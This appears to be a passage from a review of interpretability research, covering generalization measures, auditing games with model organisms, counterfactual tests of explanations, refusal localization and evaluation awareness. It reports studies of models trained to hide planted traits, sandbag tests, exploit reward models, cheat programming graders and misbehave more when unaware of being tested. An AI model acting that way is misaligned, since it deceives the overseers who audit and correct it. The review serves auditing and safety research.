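| True generalization gap plus a little noise, for comparison | 0.71 | 0.49 |

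Sharpness did best, ranking about 74% of all pairs correctly. Some measures derived from theory did worse than guessing. For example, networks with a higher spectral bound usually generalized better, although in theory they should generalize worse.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages hide failures. It tested 24 measures derived from the earlier study on networks trained on two image datasets, using 1.6 million comparisons. Each test checked whether a measure predicted which of two settings that differed in one choice would generalize better. Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it predicted the wrong direction with every random seed.

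The standard is strict, since a measure fails if it does badly on a single pair of settings. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and some did well across most pairs. The measures were least reliable when depth or width changed. Width had so little effect on these networks that only 328 of the 4,000 planned width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

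Sharpness predicted generalization well in small convolutional networks, but this success also did not carry over to transformers. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured adaptive sharpness in several groups of models and found that its correlation with test error among 56 vision transformers was close to zero or negative. Across the experiments, sharpness correlated mainly with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper models did better on data unlike their training data.

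### Newer evidence on flatness

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, offer one reason for the conflicting results. They compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained using standard methods for improving generalization, such as weight decay and altered copies of the training images. The second group often had sharper minima but generalized better. Within the first group, flatter networks had smaller gaps between training and test performance, but networks trained with both the altered images and an optimizer designed to find flat minima showed no such trend. Someone who studied only the ordinary networks would conclude that flatness goes with good generalization, but comparing the two groups might lead to the opposite conclusion, a kind of disagreement statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

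Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, went beyond correlation by changing the structures during training. In neural collapse, a network's activations for images of the same class bunch tightly together. This often accompanies good generalization, but when they suppressed it, accuracy on new images was unaffected. They then rewarded networks for being sharp rather than flat. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, stayed around 60% instead of reaching 78%, and on a larger dataset it was 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered, although they had also introduced standard regularization at that point. They concluded that flatness is necessary for generalization.

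The conclusion also depends on how they measured flatness. To save computation, they used an upper bound that grows with the squared size of the last layer's weights. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that this bound can change while every prediction stays the same. Suppose a network scores two classes by multiplying a single input by 2 and by 1. Changing these weights to 12 and 11 adds the same amount to both scores, so the probabilities don't change. But the sum of squared weights rises from 5 to 265, which makes the bound 53 times as large.

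Opazo took 45 trained networks and made a copy of each with identical predictions but a bound 100 times as large. After one training step that used the bound, the two versions made different predictions in all 45 pairs. Their predictions stayed the same when Opazo used a corrected bound, which subtracts the part that all classes share. The factor of 100 was deliberately extreme, but in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks the shared part inflated the bound by only 10–12% at first. Longer runs confirmed that rewarding the original bound lowers accuracy, by about 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and that accuracy recovers later. Runs with the corrected bound gave inconsistent results. The training term clearly harms generalization, but it is uncertain whether it does so by making the minimum sharper.

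### Is prediction enough?

On the pragmatic view of interpretability, researchers should judge their work by whether it is measurably useful, even if they can't show they have found the real mechanism. Li and colleagues defend a version of this view, in which researchers should test their understanding of a model by predicting its responses to new inputs as well as by intervening. They compare this to knowing the tolerances of a well-understood instrument, and so where it may fail. If researchers can use a hierarchical head to correctly predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar strings, the head is useful in this way regardless of how much it contributes to that behavior. Such predictions are also easy to check, whereas several causal accounts may fit the same ablation.

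The main reply is that we need causal knowledge to tell when a prediction will keep working. In the example with 100 models, somebody who knows that long training causes good behavior can foresee that S will become less reliable once long training becomes rare, while somebody who knows only the correlation won't find out until the predictions fail. Dziugaite and colleagues note that if an outcome is a fixed function of its causes, and a predictor has to work after every possible intervention on the variables it uses, then the causal function has the smallest worst-case error.

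Few users need a predictor to work under every possible intervention, and Dziugaite and colleagues do not require this. Causal experiments can also fail to transfer to new inputs. In Li and colleagues' models, the effect of an ablation on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones (0.24), so an experiment on familiar strings would have been a poor guide to what the models relied on elsewhere. A well-tested correlation is enough for sorting models that come from a known training process, but not for deciding what to build into the next model.

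### When to trust a structural predictor

A predictor needs testing on many independent models. If it is right about all ten held-out models, its true accuracy could still be as low as 74% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Raising that limit to 95% takes 59 models without an error. A thousand prompts given to one model don't count as a thousand models, and fine-tuned copies of one base model count for less than models trained separately. It is hard to find enough independent models among the largest ones, because few exist and many have similar training data.

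The held-out models should also differ from the original ones in the ways that future models will. In Li and colleagues' study, training settings looked like the best predictor until the researchers held out every model trained with a given setting. The same comparison shows why a structural predictor should have to beat predictions made without looking inside the model. Reporting results for the worst group of models alongside the average also helps, because an average can hide failures.

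Finally, nobody should be training or selecting models to score well on the predictor. Training can raise a score in ways unrelated to the behavior. When Opazo rewarded networks for a high flatness bound and capped only the part that affects predictions, the other part grew out of control in all five runs. Choosing the best-scoring model from a large batch has a similar but milder effect, because it favors models whose scores happen to be misleadingly good. To keep a predictor informative, developers should also check it against actual behavior whenever the training process changes.

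## Model organisms: tests with a planted cause

Researchers can check a structural predictor against what a model does, but they usually can't check an explanation this way because nobody knows the true cause of the behavior. One solution is to plant the cause by training a model to have a known trait. Such a model is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Investigators who haven't been told the trait then try to find it, and their success rate measures how well their methods work.

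### Planting a trait

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 traits in Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two kinds of training data:

- *Demonstrations:* 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the trait, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- *Documents:* 40,000 invented texts about evaluations of a fictitious model, PRISM-4, in which the evaluators observed the trait. The trained model then shows the trait when its instructions tell it that it is PRISM-4.

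After either kind of training, the models often admitted to the trait when asked, which would have made the test too easy. So the researchers used another model to draw out admissions, rewrote them to reveal nothing, and trained the models again. The weaker version of this concealment training only taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers, while the stronger version also penalized the original admissions. Combining 14 traits, two kinds of data and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models, all of which showed their trait more than the original Llama did.

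The researchers know that their training caused the trait, because the original Llama is a matched control without that training, but they don't know which weights or activations now produce it. Training on documents about flattery might strengthen a direction that the model already had, or it might change many layers slightly. The researchers can check an investigator's claim that the model flatters its users, or that the documents caused this, but they have no known mechanism to check against. Claims about the mechanism still need ablation or patching. The LACUNA experiments described earlier are a partial exception, because their designers chose which weights could store each fact.

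### Scoring an investigation

In AuditBench, the investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It chats with the target, writes up to 25,000 tokens, and then submits ten guesses. Another language model compares the guesses with the planted trait and counts the investigation as a success if any guess matches. The agent investigates each target 16 times with each tool.

Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, since nine can be wrong without lowering the score. The score also doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a hidden trait in a model with no planted one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of this on an ordinary Llama 70B. When the model was prompted not to deny having a goal, an AI auditor concluded in only 8% of attempts that there was no hidden trait. It usually reported that the model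 wanted to maximize user engagement. With two other prompts, the auditor concluded about half of the time that there was no hidden trait.

Including benign models among the targets reveals this kind of error. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the three models had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the result applies only to models that sabotage openly.

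### Human auditing games

A blind test of this kind is called an auditing game. In the best-known one, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models, the models that score answers during training. It exploited flaws in their scoring even when this made its answers worse. Three of the four teams found the objective, and all three could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

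The difference suggests that access matters. But the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped. SAE features pointed to the objective, but a search of the training data could too. Four teams is also a small sample. Even if all four had had the same access, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate between 19% and 99% (95% confidence interval).

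In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues set a harder problem. Some of their ten models deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and prompting alone was not enough to identify them. SAEs, probes and other techniques looked promising once the researchers knew which models were underperforming, but the researchers caution that this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

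Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One of the agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

### What helped in AuditBench

AuditBench extends this approach to 13 set-ups. In one, an agent can only chat with the target, and in each of the others, the same agent also has one of 12 tools. Five of the tools read or change activations. They are SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which passes an intermediate activation through the output layer to see which tokens score highest), and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other tools work only with text. The table gives success rates across all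 56 models for the text tools and for one kind of steering.

| What the agent has besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| The target writes the *user's* next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the target's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
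| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that use activations helped mainly on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training. On these, agents averaged 46.9% success with the five tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. The tools made little difference on models trained on demonstrations with the same concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they averaged about 4 percentage points below chat alone for both kinds of data. Success also depended heavily on how the target was trained. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest.

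One trait was a tendency to criticize AI regulation. The chat-only agent found it in 1 of 16 runs on one model with this trait. The agent found it in 8 runs with SAEs, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of governments, and in 14 with activation oracles. Two of the text tools with helpers reached 15, so the agent did not need to look inside the model. Another trait was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No activation tool helped the agent find it. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the trait in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

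### The gap between a reading and a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools by checking whether the outputs revealed information about the hidden trait. Outputs that passed this check often failed to help the agent, a problem they call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. In other cases the tool produced false leads. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to misbehavior they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these claims.

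The agent could also fail to interpret the right evidence. One organism cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. SAEs showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The connection is clear if you already know the trait, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

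This affects how we should read published examples in which a feature seems to explain a behavior. Researchers usually know the behavior already, and recognizing a matching feature among thousands is much easier than working out the behavior from the features. The gap may depend on the investigator, though, since a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same readings.

### Readable traces of narrow training

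Even when a tool does succeed on an organism, the way the researchers planted the trait may be the reason. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied organisms made by narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on data about a single subject. They ran each organism and its original model on N = 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

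$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here j is the token's position and xᵢ is one of the texts. Averaging removes most of what is particular to each text and leaves whatever the fine-tuning adds to all of them. Although the texts had nothing to do with the planted trait, when the researchers translated the difference into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and type of organism. Steering with the difference made the trace of the fine-tuning even more obvious. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model with false beliefs about baking produced something like a baking manual.

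An AI agent received these readings for 33 organisms based on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It could send five prompts to test its ideas, and it identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. The agent with the readings correctly described the training in detail for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

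Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its training error by assigning a higher probability to cake-related text in every context. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's value along the difference direction with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, by much more than with comparison directions. Predictions of ordinary web text got better in two of the three, as overfitting would imply. In the third, replacing the value along almost any direction was disruptive.

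So the direction affects the model's output, but it may not be what produces the planted trait. False beliefs about baking affect the model's answers only when somebody asks about baking, whereas this trace is present in every text. A tool that detects the trace can identify the subject of the training data, which is enough to win many auditing games.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace, so success on narrow organisms may not carry over to deployed models. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding just one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly weakened the trace, but in one model it also weakened the planted beliefs.

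### The same trait, trained in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that mixing is an unreliable remedy. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless traits (false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations) in two models with about 1 billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same trait showed it about equally often, because an organism that showed it more might be easier to read for that reason alone.

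In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into the training data made the trait harder to find in two, made it easier in two, and made no difference in four. Training a fresh model from another family on an organism's answers hid traces more effectively. Activation oracles identified the trait in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained organisms but in 16.3% on these "students". The students may carry less of a trace because they learn the trait from text in the organism's ordinary style, without seeing the artificial training data.

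*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) looked for the opposite problem, organisms that training has damaged. It examined 80 published organisms that follow a hidden rule when advising whether to buy a car. Their training had rewarded only a bare "yes" or "no". On a test of general conversation, they scored 86% as high as the original model, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. An investigator who asks such a model to explain itself may get no explanation, which makes tools that read activations look better by comparison.

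Wang and colleagues then planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates a target answer, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. DPO preserved more of the original model's medical knowledge. Averaging the weights of the trained and the original model preserved still more overall:

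$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one organism with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, while values of 0.6 or less made it too weak to count. Wang and colleagues recommend against mixing in chat data by default, contrary to Minder and colleagues' advice. Mixing it in made the organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because they picked up the formatting of the added conversations. These organisms already showed almost no readable trace without the chat data.

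An AI auditor then investigated the 163 organisms that had learned their bias well enough. It did best on race and worst on age, largely because the organisms' written reasoning used race far more often. When they chose the biased answer, their reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age 9%. SAEs, steering toward honesty, and the Jacobian lens (a relative of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers) all improved the auditor's score on race. On age, steering lowered the score by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. In one case, a steered answer mentioned lithium, a drug the patient was not taking. The auditor pursued a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested for age bias.

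The study also concludes that measures of realism, such as general knowledge and natural reasoning, predict how well an audit will go, but the evidence is thin. Of 60 correlations between these measures and the auditor's scores, only one remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Correlations with the tools' raw readings were stronger but inconsistent. Better medical accuracy was associated with more relevant readings for the race bias, while better conversation was associated with fewer for the gender bias. Wang and colleagues note that all of these findings are correlational. The direct comparisons of training methods, in AuditBench and by Szablewski and colleagues, are better evidence that the training method changes the result of an audit.

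### CHIVE: behaviors that nobody planted

The alternative is to study behaviors that arose on their own. Their causes are unknown, but researchers can still test what a proposed cause predicts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 answers to each.
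2. Have an AI investigator flag unexpected behavior.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new answers each time, and measure how often the behavior still occurs.
4. Have a separate AI judge check whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator changed only the input names, to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused it.

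These experiments change the prompt rather than the model's internals, so they can show that the names caused the error but not which internal structure produced it. Still, an explanation based on internals should be able to predict their results. Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit will substantially change how often the behavior occurs". They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by 15 or less, and they left out the cases in between.

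An AI predictor then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the *transcript-only baseline*, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also consult an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder (a model trained to describe an activation in words). The researchers chose these tools because they had helped in earlier auditing games with fine-tuned models. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

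The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability of ranking a true claim above a false one (0.5 is chance).

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

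No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help on a second target model or when the predictor could consult them more often.

### Why the tools did not help

The predictor did use the readings. Those from the natural-language autoencoder changed its verdict on 10–16% of claims, usually to "this edit won't matter". Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two changes roughly canceled out.

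The main problem was that the readings rarely linked a feature of the prompt to the behavior it caused. They usually mentioned both, but the transcript already showed these. Only three of the natural-language autoencoder's 479 true claims stated that the feature caused the behavior. The predictor had to infer causes from concepts that appeared near each other, and it could get them badly wrong. In one case, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The readings mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor, which had answered correctly from the transcript alone, now concluded that the name came from Gemma's knowledge of celebrities and that changing the default would make no difference.

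This also explains the contrast with model organisms. Narrow fine-tuning adds a concept that is out of place in most conversations, so an investigator can look in the readings for anything the prompt does not mention. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt, so it does not stand out in the readings.

### How far the result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic uses such tools to study more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader. Models may represent such behavior more distinctly, which would make the tools more useful. The experiment also tested only tools that read activations, and methods that trace computations through the weights might find the link those tools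 missed.

The tools could also be defended as a way to suggest hypotheses, which people then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model did something strange. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

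They still consider the tools valuable, because the tools provide evidence about internal states that is not available any other way. But they advise treating causal claims based on the readings as only suggestive, and confirming them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. This applies even to claims that don't sound causal. For example, "The model believed its shortcut was legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut without that belief. They also suggest that system cards separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

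Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, commented on its forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He called the study a fair test and said it had lowered his confidence in these tools. But he had expected them to help most where experiments on prompts are hard to run. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it suspects a test, without mentioning the suspicion. Researchers could check this by making the scenario more realistic and seeing whether the behavior changes, but it is hard to convince a model that it has a real opportunity to kill someone.

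## Claims about refusal, evaluation awareness and misalignment

Researchers have changed models' weights or activations to test several prominent claims about safety. The experiments support some of these claims, but usually in a narrower form.

### Where refusal is stored

Models mostly learn to refuse harmful requests during safety training, which changes their weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) asked which of the changed weights produce the refusals. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair have the same architecture, but only one has had safety training. The researchers copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model and counted refusals. This tests whether the copied weights are enough to produce refusals in combination with the rest of the receiving model, which an ablation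 doesn't test.

The largest test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all chosen because the safety-trained model refused them and the other model answered them. This selection guarantees that the two models score 100 and 0, and the hybrids fall in between.

| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
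| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

The MLP weights clearly matter more, but the figure of 8 understates the importance of the attention weights. With the MLP weights copied, the model still answers 39 harmful requests, and copying the attention weights as well would nearly recreate the safety-trained model, which refuses them all. The comparison is also uneven because the MLPs in this architecture hold about seven times as many weights as the attention parts.

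Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers. In all six searches for the best combination, they picked the same block first, about a third of the way through the network, and they describe refusal as concentrated there. But this block never beat the next best by more than one refusal in 30, and in two of the six searches it tied for first. On the 100 harmful requests, it restored 13 refusals and the next best block restored 11. They had to copy six of the seven blocks to restore 64.

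Later training and cleverly worded prompts can easily weaken refusal. Zong and colleagues call its concentration in a few layers a "plausible explanation" for this, but they did not test it. A test would compare how well refusal survives ordinary further training in models where it is concentrated and in models where it is spread out. Spreading it out might not help if later training changes every layer a little. The evidence for concentration is also weak, since the best block restores only 13 refusals out of 100. The strongest conclusion is that, in these two pairs, safety-trained MLP weights are enough to transfer a large share of the refusals that distinguish the models, and in one pair they also transfer many false refusals.

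Research on activations has also produced more than one account of refusal. Zong and colleagues cite two, both based on successful interventions. A 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in each model that strongly influenced refusal, while a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues found several such directions.

### Geometric traces of alignment training

Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *MENTIS*, also compared models before and after alignment training, but they took measurements without intervening. Each of their four pairs consists of an instruction-tuned model and a version with further training on preferences between answers. Their main score, torsion, measures how much activations rotate from one layer to the next. Let C hold the activations for a text's T tokens at layer ℓ, with their mean subtracted. Then

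$$M_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\,C_\ell^{\top} C_{\ell+1}, \qquad \text{torsion}_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{M_\ell - M_\ell^{\top}}{2} \right\rVert$$

Subtracting the transpose cancels the symmetric part of the relationship between the layers and leaves the part that acts like a rotation.

Preference training changed torsion more for value-laden concepts, such as justice, than for factual ones (1.74 against 1.47 on average). The largest change was for war, which the benchmark classes as factual. Comparing a model with itself gave differences below 0.0001, which rules out numerical error. But any further training might have a similar effect, and testing this would require a control model given the same amount of training on something unrelated to values.

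The models in each pair differ in their training, so the study is evidence that training changed the geometry. Saha and colleagues leave the question of whether this change affects behavior to later work, and they present the layer with the largest change as a place to try patching or steering. Zong and colleagues have the stronger experiment, since they changed the weights and observed a change in refusal. However, their remark about fragility goes further beyond their evidence than anything Saha and colleagues infer from torsion.

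### Does refusal depend on reasoning?

Another explanation for weak safeguards is that models refuse by recognizing surface patterns, without working out why a request is harmful. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tried to test this by disabling attention heads used for reasoning. They trained a probe on each head to tell right from wrong answers to commonsense questions, then switched off the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes in the first 11 layers.

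| Model | Reasoning accuracy before | After | Safe responses before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% | 23.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% | 33.4% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% | 32.8% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

They conclude that current safety alignment is largely superficial and does not depend on deep reasoning.

The way they chose the heads weakens this conclusion. They report that in the first 11 layers, the reasoning probes were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. Llama 2 7B has 352 heads in those layers, and each probe was tested on about 300 examples. If none of the heads carried relevant information, the best 10% would still score above roughly 54% by luck. The disabled heads may therefore be close to a random selection, and switching off about 35 early heads could make commonsense answers worse by damaging the model generally.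 Removing random heads from the same layers would show how much of the drop is related to reasoning.

The safety scores are not very informative either. The harmful requests were direct, and the models already handled these almost perfectly, so a change in how well they recognize harm would be hard to detect. Another language model judged whether each response was harmful, so a damaged model that wrote nonsense would pass. Backup heads could also have compensated for the disabled ones and hidden an effect, as happens in other ablations. The experiment shows that these models can respond safely to direct harmful requests without the disabled heads. It did not test the claim that matters, which is about disguised requests, where reasoning has more to contribute.

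A training comparison in the same paper is more relevant to that question. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on refusals with and without written reasoning. On harmful requests that had been rephrased, encoded or translated, the average rate of harmful answers was 26.0% after training without reasoning and 7.6% after training with it. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so the model trained on it also received much more text about harm from a stronger model, which alone might account for part of the improvement.

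### A workspace for flexible reasoning

An Anthropic study from July 2026 separates reasoning from other processing more carefully. It draws on global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialized processes that run in parallel without awareness. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of these processes can access.

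Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something with a similar function in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to the activation at token t would change the final layer's activation at the same or a later token t′, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

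$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and passing the result through the output layer gives a ranked list of words. The same calculation gives each word in the vocabulary a direction. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues call the space of such combinations of directions the J-space.

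To test what the directions do, the researchers swap an activation's values along two of them and leave the rest unchanged. When the model has silently chosen a sport, swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changes the sport it names. This is not very surprising, because the method selects directions for their influence on the model's output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a more informative case. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, but it answers 6 after the researchers swap "spider" for "ant". Neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer, so the model must be using the concept as an intermediate step.

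Another experiment shows that a concept can be readable inside a model without affecting how it does a task. The researchers gave the model eight passages, one of them in Spanish, and set four tasks for each. The name of the language was readable about equally often in all four tasks, but swapping it affected only two of them.

| Task | Result of swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|
| Name the language | The model answers "French" |
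| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo replaces García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | The model still writes fluent Spanish |
| Detect an anomaly in the passage | Little or no change |

Someone who read only the activations would find "Spanish" every time but could not tell when the model's response depended on it. The model does use the fact that the text is Spanish when it continues the passage, but through other activations.

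Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions that take two steps of reasoning. The ablation barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but performance on translation and summarization fell below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its steps, as one would expect if the removed directions hold intermediate results.

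The researchers also found a small set of attention heads that seem to pass J-space content between tokens. When they inserted a concept into the model's activations, the model normally detected and reported it 54% of the time. Removing these heads cut the rate to 9%, while removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. Removing the identified heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

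### What outside experts made of it

Anthropic published responses from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the contributors, considered a simpler explanation for the swaps. "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for things French, so changing the country would also change the capital without an intermediate step. If so, swapping either word should work about equally well. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept ("France") worked much better, which counts against the simpler explanation. Nanda's team reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, although the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts.

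Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the modern form of the theory, call the finding a landmark. They see close parallels in the J-space's small capacity, its wide connections to the rest of the network, and the way different tasks can use the same content. They also proposed tests based on experiments on people, and Gurnee and colleagues ran some of these tests. In one, a passage implied a concept such as France without naming it, and the model had to either name the concept or give a *different* example of the same category. Removing the concept's direction from the early workspace layers hardly affected naming, but it made the model say the word it was supposed to avoid about five times as often. Those layers seem to be needed to hold back an obvious answer but not to give it.

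Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. The J-space also uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing, while the theory predicts specialized neurons. They add that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events, and urge caution in comparing it to the human mind.

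The evidence that the J-space plays a role in flexible reasoning is therefore strong, whether or not "workspace" is the right name for it. But this evidence does not show that reading the J-space will reveal whether a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practiced misbehavior might bypass the J-space, just as writing Spanish does.

### Suppressing signs of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has detected the test, its results are a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Developers have tried to measure this effect by suppressing the internal signs of recognition and repeating the test.

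Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic steered the model's activations to reduce its awareness of being tested (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, September 2025). *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the model increasingly recognized tests as its training progressed, and that SAE features related to evaluations became more active. The researchers steered against these features, and also along directions built from contrasting prompts, such as ones that called a scenario fictional or real. The model then mentioned being tested less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of an essay on interpretability, says the rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to 8% and calls the second figure more realistic. But 8% is the rate for a model with altered activations, and an unaltered model that believes a situation is real could misbehave more or less often.

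The usual control is to steer with an unrelated direction at the same strength. A replication by the UK AI Security Institute on GLM-5, an open-weight model, casts doubt on this control because unrelated directions may not be neutral, according to the news site gentic.news. If a direction about shelf placement also changes how often a model attempts blackmail, then part of the effect comes from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. A convincing result would have to differ clearly from the effects of many unrelated directions.

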